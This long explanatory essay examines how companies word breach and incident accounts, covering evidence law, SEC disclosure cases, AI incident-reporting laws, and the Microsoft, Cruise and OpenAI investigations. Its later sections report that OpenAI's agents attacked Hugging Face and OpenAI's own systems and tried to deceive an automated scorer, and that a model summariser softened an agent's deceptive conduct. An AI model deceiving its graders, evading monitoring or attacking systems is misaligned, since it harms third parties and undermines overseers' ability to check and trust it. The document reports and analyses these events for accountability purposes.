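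A company's wording can matter less when it has a good reputation. Gwebu, Wang and Wang (2018), in *The Role of Corporate Reputation and Crisis Response Strategies*, found that a good reputation protected a company's market value after a data breach and made its choice of response less important. For companies with weaker reputations, only some responses reduced the loss. Investors therefore seem to give companies with good reputations less reason to explain themselves well.

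The best-known evidence for accepting blame comes from annual reports. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens found that companies that took responsibility for poor performance had higher share prices a year later, according to Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. Lee's explanation is that a company that accepts blame appears in control of its results.

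The finding covers a year, which is much longer than most of these studies cover, but it is a correlation. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, notes that few executives accept blame in their letters to shareholders. If the few who do already have a solution, their admissions would predict a recovery without causing it. Unlike a data breach, poor sales also don't usually create victims who can sue over the admission.

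Blaming outside events can work if the story is believable. In an experiment described by Emory University (2004), participants read that an earthquake had caused a retailer's bad results. They made more favourable predictions about the company's future when the epicentre was near its stores. When the epicentre was far away, the excuse could backfire. Readers of breach notices can rarely make such a check, because they have no comparable way to judge how hard a "sophisticated attacker" was to stop.

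### What a trust score leaves out

Most of these experiments used invented companies, and participants had nothing to lose. Several used students, and Ma and Zhan found that the choice of participants affected the results. The researchers also showed participants the company's response, while many real victims see only a headline or throw the letter away. Even in the laboratory, 26% of the students in Kim and colleagues' second experiment got at least one of four questions wrong about what they had just seen and read.

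A more basic limitation is that the researchers count a rise in trust as success, whether or not the trust is deserved. In the experiment with the accountant, a denial counts as successful if students trust her more, even when she did cheat and an employer would be mistaken to believe her.

*From Messaging to Behavioral Strategy* (2022) criticises research on crisis communication for focusing on reputation and blame avoidance while neglecting the public's interests. In Bovens's terms, these studies measure whether the audience is satisfied, not whether anyone could question the company or impose consequences. Share prices are an even worse measure of accountability, since investors can gain when a company avoids paying its victims.

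Researchers could use the same methods to compare two versions of Larkfield's letter. They could ask readers afterwards who had decided to go without the monitoring tool, or check a month later how many had frozen their credit. A version with a warm apology might earn more trust, but fewer readers might answer correctly or freeze their credit if they felt reassured enough to stop before the appendix.

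## How the law shapes what companies write

Before Larkfield could send its patients a warm apology, its lawyers would consider how each sentence might sound in court. American evidence law gives them good reasons to prefer guarded wording. Securities law and the new rules on AI incidents instead encourage candour, by penalising misleading statements or requiring companies to report certain facts.

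### Why an admission costs more than a denial

Courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it says. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) makes an exception for the opposing party's own statements. If Larkfield writes "We should have bought that tool last year" in a letter, a patient who sues can show it to the jury. The rule also covers what employees say about their work while employed, so a patient can also use an engineer's chat message against Larkfield.

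Larkfield can't normally use its own letter to prove that it was careful, because the letter would still be hearsay if Larkfield offered it as evidence. Denying something in a public account does almost nothing to help the company in court, though an admission can hurt it. Larkfield could still argue that its admission was mistaken, but its lawyers would prefer to avoid having to do so.

Some states prevent part of an apology from being used as evidence of liability. California's Evidence Code bars accident victims and their families from using an expression of sympathy this way, but lets them use an accompanying statement of fault. The rule covers sympathy for pain, suffering or death, so it probably doesn't apply to a stolen dental record. Lawyers still have reason to accept "we regret the concern this may cause" and cross out "we are sorry that we left the server open".

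Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if Larkfield installs a monitoring tool after the theft, a patient can't use that to prove that Larkfield had been negligent. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that the rule is meant to encourage companies to make things safer. Without it, Larkfield might put off buying the tool for fear of looking negligent.

This protection has several gaps. A court may admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes this. If Larkfield's managers testify that no tool could have caught the open server, the patient's lawyer can bring up the one they later bought. The rule also limits only how parties use the evidence at trial, and does not stop a regulator or a reporter from using it. It may not cover the analysis behind the repair or, as Schwarcz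 and colleagues point out, the parts of a report that describe measures the company never took.

Larkfield can therefore write "We have installed a tool that detects open servers" fairly safely, but it can't safely add "because we should have had one last year". A notice that lists repairs without explaining why the company needed them closely fits the law's distinction.

### Investigations without a report

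Two other doctrines let a company withhold its investigators' work from opponents in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants who help the lawyers give it. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a patient's lawyer can ask whether the password check was off but may not be able to read what Larkfield's experts wrote about it.

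After a breach, companies often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires the technical investigators. The bank Capital One did this in 2019, after a thief took data on 100 million customers. Its law firm directed the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the defences had failed and what to fix. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing. The court found that the report was not legally protected because its "driving force" was business rather than legal advice. It based this partly on the fact that Capital One had shared the report with technical staff and managers, who could use it.

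To study how such rulings affect lawyers' behaviour, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They reached lawyers at 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber-insurers, but did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Recording made people uncomfortable, so one researcher took notes, and the team later sent participants a summary to check. Such interviews can show how lawyers reason, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show how common each practice is.

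None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer had commissioned written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling, but in at most a quarter afterwards.

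When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a server vulnerable. Some of this editing is reasonable, since security firms may add stock recommendations to sell more services. But it can also keep investigators from naming a fault plainly, as happened at General Motors, where an engineer couldn't write "defect".

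Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If experts propose nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of a later breach can ask about the other six. Investigators replied that technical staff need such a list to get money from their managers. At Larkfield, a written recommendation from an outside expert might have persuaded the managers to buy the monitoring tool, but if they had still refused, the recommendation would have been evidence against them.

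Several lawyers said they were least likely to ask for a report when a company's security had been very poor. One would rather tell opponents "I'm sorry, we don't have one" than fight over a document. As a result, the least is written down about the companies with the worst security, which also makes public accounts harder to check.

This caution may be excessive. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. They suggest that law firms specialising in breaches emphasise privilege partly because it keeps the firms in charge of the response. Their interviews can't prove that motive, though several participants suspected it too.

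### What a company must tell investors

Securities law makes it risky for a company to write too little. Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report major events, a company that has a material cyber incident must describe the material aspects of its nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material effects on the company. The filing deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, so the company may not delay that decision unreasonably. If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must say so and amend the filing later.

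Item 1.05 does not ask for a cause. If Larkfield were a listed company, it could comply without mentioning the password check.

The rule took effect in December 2023, too late to apply to the best-known disputes about wording, which depended on older rules against misleading investors. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four technology companies that the SolarWinds attackers had probably also breached. The SEC said each had "negligently minimized" its incident, according to Password Protected's *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024). The SEC's announcement, which Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, lists the penalties.

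| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had already taken gigabytes of its data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | General language about cyber risks | An intruder had been in its systems | $995,000 |
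| Mimecast | An intruder had taken some code and accessed encrypted login details | What kind of code the intruder had taken, and how many login details were involved | $990,000 |

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that, after the intrusions, Unisys and Check Point kept risk warnings much like their earlier ones. A company that writes "intruders could steal our data" after a theft makes a true statement about the future, but investors may conclude that no theft has happened yet. Breach letters use "may" in a similar way, though often because the company doesn't know what happened.

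Avaya's "limited number" is a harder case, because the phrase was accurate about the emails and 145 files may not matter much to an investor. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. They accused the agency of relying on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. The SEC had reasoned that all four companies sold technology to large businesses and governments, so news of a breach could drive customers away. That risk gives investors good reason to care about the intrusions, but less reason to care about the 145 files.

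The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested either argument. The penalties were also small. Unisys paid roughly 0.2% of its annual revenue of about $2 billion.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

A court did test similar arguments in the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. In October 2023 the agency sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It challenged the company's statements about its security practices and its warnings that presented cyberattacks as hypothetical, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2025). The SEC also argued, unusually, that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls.

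The SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds challenged the company's filing of 14 December 2020, which blamed a "highly sophisticated" attack. SolarWinds wrote that the malicious code "could potentially allow" an attacker to compromise customers' servers, but the SEC said the company already knew of customers that had been attacked. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim and most of the others, finding that the SEC was relying on hindsight and speculation. He found that the filing as a whole made clear that the attack was serious, and that SolarWinds had written it only two days after learning of the malicious code.

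The main claim that survived was about a statement SolarWinds had on its website before the attack. It described the company's passwords and access controls as better than its own staff had found them to be. That confident statement proved legally riskier for SolarWinds than the hedged language it used after the attack.

In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. Instead, the SEC dropped the case in November and can't bring the same claims again, so no court decided whether the website statement was misleading. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. By then the agency had new leadership, and Peirce and Uyeda were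 part of its majority.

A company that hedges its first filing probably has less to fear from the SEC now than it did in 2023. Shareholders can still sue, and SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle a suit by its shareholders.

### What AI developers must report

California and New York have passed laws on incidents involving the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has two separate sets of duties. As of December 2026, not all of these laws and duties apply.

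| Rule | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does the report have to give a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: the most advanced general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, under the code |
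| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days | The duty depends on a likely link between the system and the harm |

State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
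- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

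The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could comply with a few sentences that describe only what the model did. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. The developer must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

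New York's law uses the same definitions, four items and 24-hour rule. Its 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has good reason to believe so, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. A developer can therefore report an incident on time and still blame a contractor or a user for it.

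The Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify under these definitions. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring" and whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so the public can't check what a developer tells either state. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028.

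California and New York also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which legislators reduced from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These bans may not cover what companies say in ordinary accounts of incidents. For example, OpenAI's claim that its security team had discovered the Hugging Face activity "internally" was more about the company's vigilance than about catastrophic risk.

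The EU asks companies for much more about causes. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report such incidents and possible remedies. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

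A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, the code calls for a chain of events and a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, describes the root cause analysis as covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Such an analysis would show that a monitor was off, but not necessarily who had turned down a request to switch it on.

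The same chapter promises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That should reassure a developer's lawyers, but the promise does not bind American courts, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether it will hold in practice. EU confidentiality rules protect the reports, so the public will not normally see them.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. The EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

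### Which rules would produce better accounts

Legislators could require companies to disclose more, protect them when they are candid, or punish them for misleading statements. Nobody seems to have compared these approaches on similar incidents, so the choice among them depends on indirect evidence.

The evidence best supports requiring particular content, based on the breach letters that Zou and colleagues studied and the prescribed wording of recall letters. But companies tend to provide only what is required. California requires a short statement, so companies will probably provide no more than that. Early deadlines also lead companies to guess, and Anthropic needed six weeks to reach a better explanation of its models' behaviour. The EU code handles this well by calling for a quick first report and a full one later.

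Disclosure rules can also help criminals. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had failed to disclose the attack.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege to encourage candour in work done after a breach. A company could share its investigators' report with insurers and regulators without having to give it to people who sue, but it would have to disclose standard forensic evidence. This would probably lead to more written reports, and so to better repairs. However, Larkfield's patients might receive the server logs without the expert's opinion that the company should have bought the monitoring tool. The researchers accept that the privilege would weaken accountability without the disclosure duty, so a legislature that passed the privilege alone could leave victims worse off. A company might also be less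 frank in public than in its internal report, because it would still want to reassure its customers.

Penalties for misleading statements deal most directly with wording, but they can encourage companies to say nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over a pure omission under a central part of the main anti-fraud rule. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. Avaya took a legal risk by writing "limited number", and if it had no duty to disclose the breach, writing nothing might have been safer. Van Leeuwen considered omitting both the actor and the action the hardest omission to detect, and it can also be the hardest to punish.

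The most promising approach is to require companies to answer a better question and penalize them for lying. Regulators could ask, "Had anyone proposed a measure that would probably have prevented this incident, and what did the company decide?" None of the AI reporting rules directly requires this information. Larkfield would have to disclose the refused request for a monitoring tool, and a regulator could check a "no" against the company's emails. Companies should answer in the final report, after they have had time to investigate, and the answer should be public unless publishing it would help attackers.

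The main danger is that staff would stop putting such requests in writing. During the SolarWinds case, security leaders feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought such fears did little to stop companies from checking their security before a breach. But some lawyers already tone down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible one in draft. A question about past warnings would give lawyers another reason to soften or withhold assessments.

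## What outside investigators found, and on whose terms

If a regulator asked Larkfield whether anyone had proposed a measure that would have prevented the theft, someone outside the company would have to check the answer. How well they could check it would depend on what Larkfield let them see and who made the final decision about what they published. Outsiders who examined Microsoft, the robotaxi company Cruise and OpenAI worked on very different terms.

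### The crash dump Microsoft never found

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra.

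On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published its explanation of how the key was stolen, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. The company wrote that a system crash in April 2021 had produced a crash dump, a snapshot of what the software was doing. A fault had let the key into the snapshot, which was then moved to a less protected network. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network.

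Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the company realised soon after publication that its post was inaccurate, and admitted this to the board, a US government body, in November 2023. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it, when the board had asked about it repeatedly and was finishing its review.

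In its September post, Microsoft put its hedge in the wrong place. It wrote that it had no logs of the theft itself and called its explanation "the most probable mechanism", but it presented the key's presence in the crash dump as a finding. A careful reader would have thought that only the last step was uncertain. Microsoft also wrote "this issue has been corrected" after each of three faults it listed in the sequence. Customers could easily conclude that it had closed the hackers' route to the key, although it didn't know what that route was.

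Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed because customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk, and because Microsoft couldn't be sure it had fixed the weakness without knowing how it had lost the key.

In its March correction, Microsoft wrote that its earlier post had said the hackers' access "may have resulted from a crash dump", although the post had been much more definite. The post had also stated as fact that staff moved the crash dump, but Microsoft now said it had "intended to indicate" only that such a move was not prohibited and could have happened.

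The board's review contains no evidence that Microsoft knew the explanation was false when it published it, but leaving it uncorrected is harder to defend. When the board asked in writing about its plans, Microsoft answered that describing the updates it was considering to its public statements would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege. Companies usually use that privilege to withhold an investigator's report, but Microsoft used it to avoid discussing a correction to a blog post.

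The board also traced the intrusion to decisions the September post did not mention. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. That year, Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process contributed to a major outage, but it had no automatic replacement system and no alert for old keys. The board spoke to Google, Amazon and Oracle and found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. It accepted that the attackers were highly skilled but still called the intrusion preventable.

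The board had no power to demand evidence. Microsoft cooperated, but many of the review's footnotes cite only a meeting with the company. The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't have the necessary logs. The board could show that Microsoft's explanation lacked evidence, but it couldn't supply a better one. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members.

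### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then wrongly treated the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had described the crash. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that staff did not know about the dragging when they issued their first press statement. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, but Cruise did not update the statement or show journalists the full video.

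Cruise met officials on 3 October and chose to let the video "speak for itself". Its employees did not mention the dragging aloud, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in the video. Fortune (2024) reported that in early communications Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

That statement was true but badly misleading, because a listener would naturally assume that the car had stayed where it stopped. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting media reports that their car, rather than the human driver's, had caused the accident. They were right about the cause of the first collision, but focused on it so much that they left out what their own car did next.

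Omitting the dragging had more serious consequences in Cruise's written reports. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" of such incidents. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports on 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November. It was required to describe what the full video showed even though NHTSA had received the video before the first report.

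Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The form asked what happened after the crash, so Cruise could be punished for an incomplete account that ended when the car first stopped, even if it contained no invented facts. A reporter who received the same account had no such form to rely on.

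One of Cruise's claims was closer to false. On 24 October, the day California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, the company posted that it was "proactively sharing information" with state and federal authorities, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. The post fairly described how NHTSA got the video, but not how the state's utilities commission did. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the commission, declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had sent the video on 19 October in response to a request, and had not offered it before.

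The commission's response, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for incomplete information and misleading public comments. The penalties came to about $2.1 million:

| Authority | Penalty | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
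| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of two required reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Providing a false record |

The first was the maximum the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). The prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years if Cruise met their conditions.

Officials accepted much of Cruise's account of the collision itself. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the woman, and NHTSA wrote in its settlement that the car was "unable to avoid colliding" with her. Whether the car could have avoided her had no bearing on whether Cruise's reports were complete. The settlement required Cruise to plan how its future reports would describe its automated system's role. Cruise reviewed its old reports and added details to four of them.

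### A law firm with two clients

Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's findings even though they were harsh. The law firm blamed "poor leadership", mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

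The two conclusions can both be true. The firm relied heavily on Cruise's attempts to show officials the video, while the charge concerned the written report, and a company can try to influence an investigation without intending to deceive investigators. Still, a reader who knew only the firm's conclusion would have expected a milder outcome.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. The report noted that Cruise operated largely independently, which may explain the difference, but readers could not judge what GM had known or advised.

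Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents with them. This gave Cruise a reason to be candid that Microsoft lacked when it refused to discuss its blog post.

Luu, who writes about the software industry, argues that the conduct the firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that most large ones are probably less open than Cruise. If so, an investigation with 88 interviews and a search of company messages would make many other companies' accounts look as bad as Cruise's.

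### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

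OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records METR read came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in May, their attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response to the incident.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for any such investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen during OpenAI's training, so readers learned about a cause in a test that other researchers had designed, but not about any cause in OpenAI's own work. The exclusion may not have been a tactic, since six days would have been far too short to study the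 training properly.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the report. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100.

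METR also acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that concern for its relations with AI companies had affected its decisions during drafting and editing. It wrote that its work depends on good relations with these companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

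METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, to read the records. The model often described events from the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries was misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR caught that error, but an investigator who uses a company's model to summarise evidence may end up repeating the kind of soft wording the investigation is meant to test.

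METR still contradicted OpenAI about why the agents had attacked, despite these terms. The terms had more influence on which questions METR could answer.

### What METR had asked for

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Its access at OpenAI fell well short of what it had proposed:

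| METR's proposal | Its access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete records | About 1,300 records, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Origins in training out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

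METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and it praised OpenAI for inviting one. The risk is that no further investigation follows, and that people treat the first as a check on the whole incident.

Anthropic announced broader terms in September. METR would have eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but an extension still requires both sides' agreement. Outsiders can't judge how well these terms worked until METR publishes its findings.

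Investigations by invitation also tend to begin after an incident has become public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industry have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. Investigators can compare many reports to find a recurring weakness. The message board that OpenAI staff saw in May would have been a good candidate for a near-miss report.

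### An investigator that needs no invitation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, inspect records and issue subpoenas (legal orders to provide evidence) without a company's consent. It still needs help from manufacturers, so it lets their engineers take part, but it excludes their lawyers and restricts what the companies can publish about the investigation.

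Tesla ran into that restriction in 2018, after a driver died in Mountain View, California, while using its Autopilot software. Tesla publicly blamed the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed the company from the investigation for releasing incomplete information, while Tesla maintained that it had chosen to leave. Two years later the NTSB found that Tesla had been partly right, because the driver had been distracted, probably by a game on his phone. But it also found two causes that Tesla controlled and had left out of its explanation. Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards a barrier, and Tesla's system for checking drivers' attention was ineffective.

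An AI equivalent of the NTSB could have asked who at OpenAI decided to let the tests continue, and OpenAI could not have ruled the question out of scope. But the NTSB took almost two years to investigate the Tesla crash, and other AI companies would need technical warnings within days. Strictly banning companies from publishing their own accounts could delay those warnings, so an AI investigator should let them publish technical details immediately while restricting early claims about cause.

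### Official responses in 2026

By December 2026, officials had begun several inquiries in response to the AI companies' disclosures but had published few conclusions. On 30 September, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face intrusion and industry-wide patterns. METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies, according to The Decoder, which gave it more evidence than OpenAI had for a claim about the whole industry. It used the pattern to argue for more scrutiny of each company rather than to excuse one.

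The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry had begun that summer, but this does not show that either company's wording prompted it. The wording could still affect the result, because the FTC can act against statements and omissions likely to mislead consumers. It may compare what the companies told the public with what their documents show they knew, which outsiders have mostly been unable to do.

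The FTC sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic had listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission also planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The differences may still affect what the investigators conclude.

Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the EU's AI Act. In July, OpenAI changed its wording from "pre-release model" to internal research prototype. The correction made little difference to Hugging Face, but it could help OpenAI argue that the exemption applies. That doesn't mean OpenAI made it for this reason. The new label also wouldn't cover every agent in the attack, because METR found that about 5% were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.
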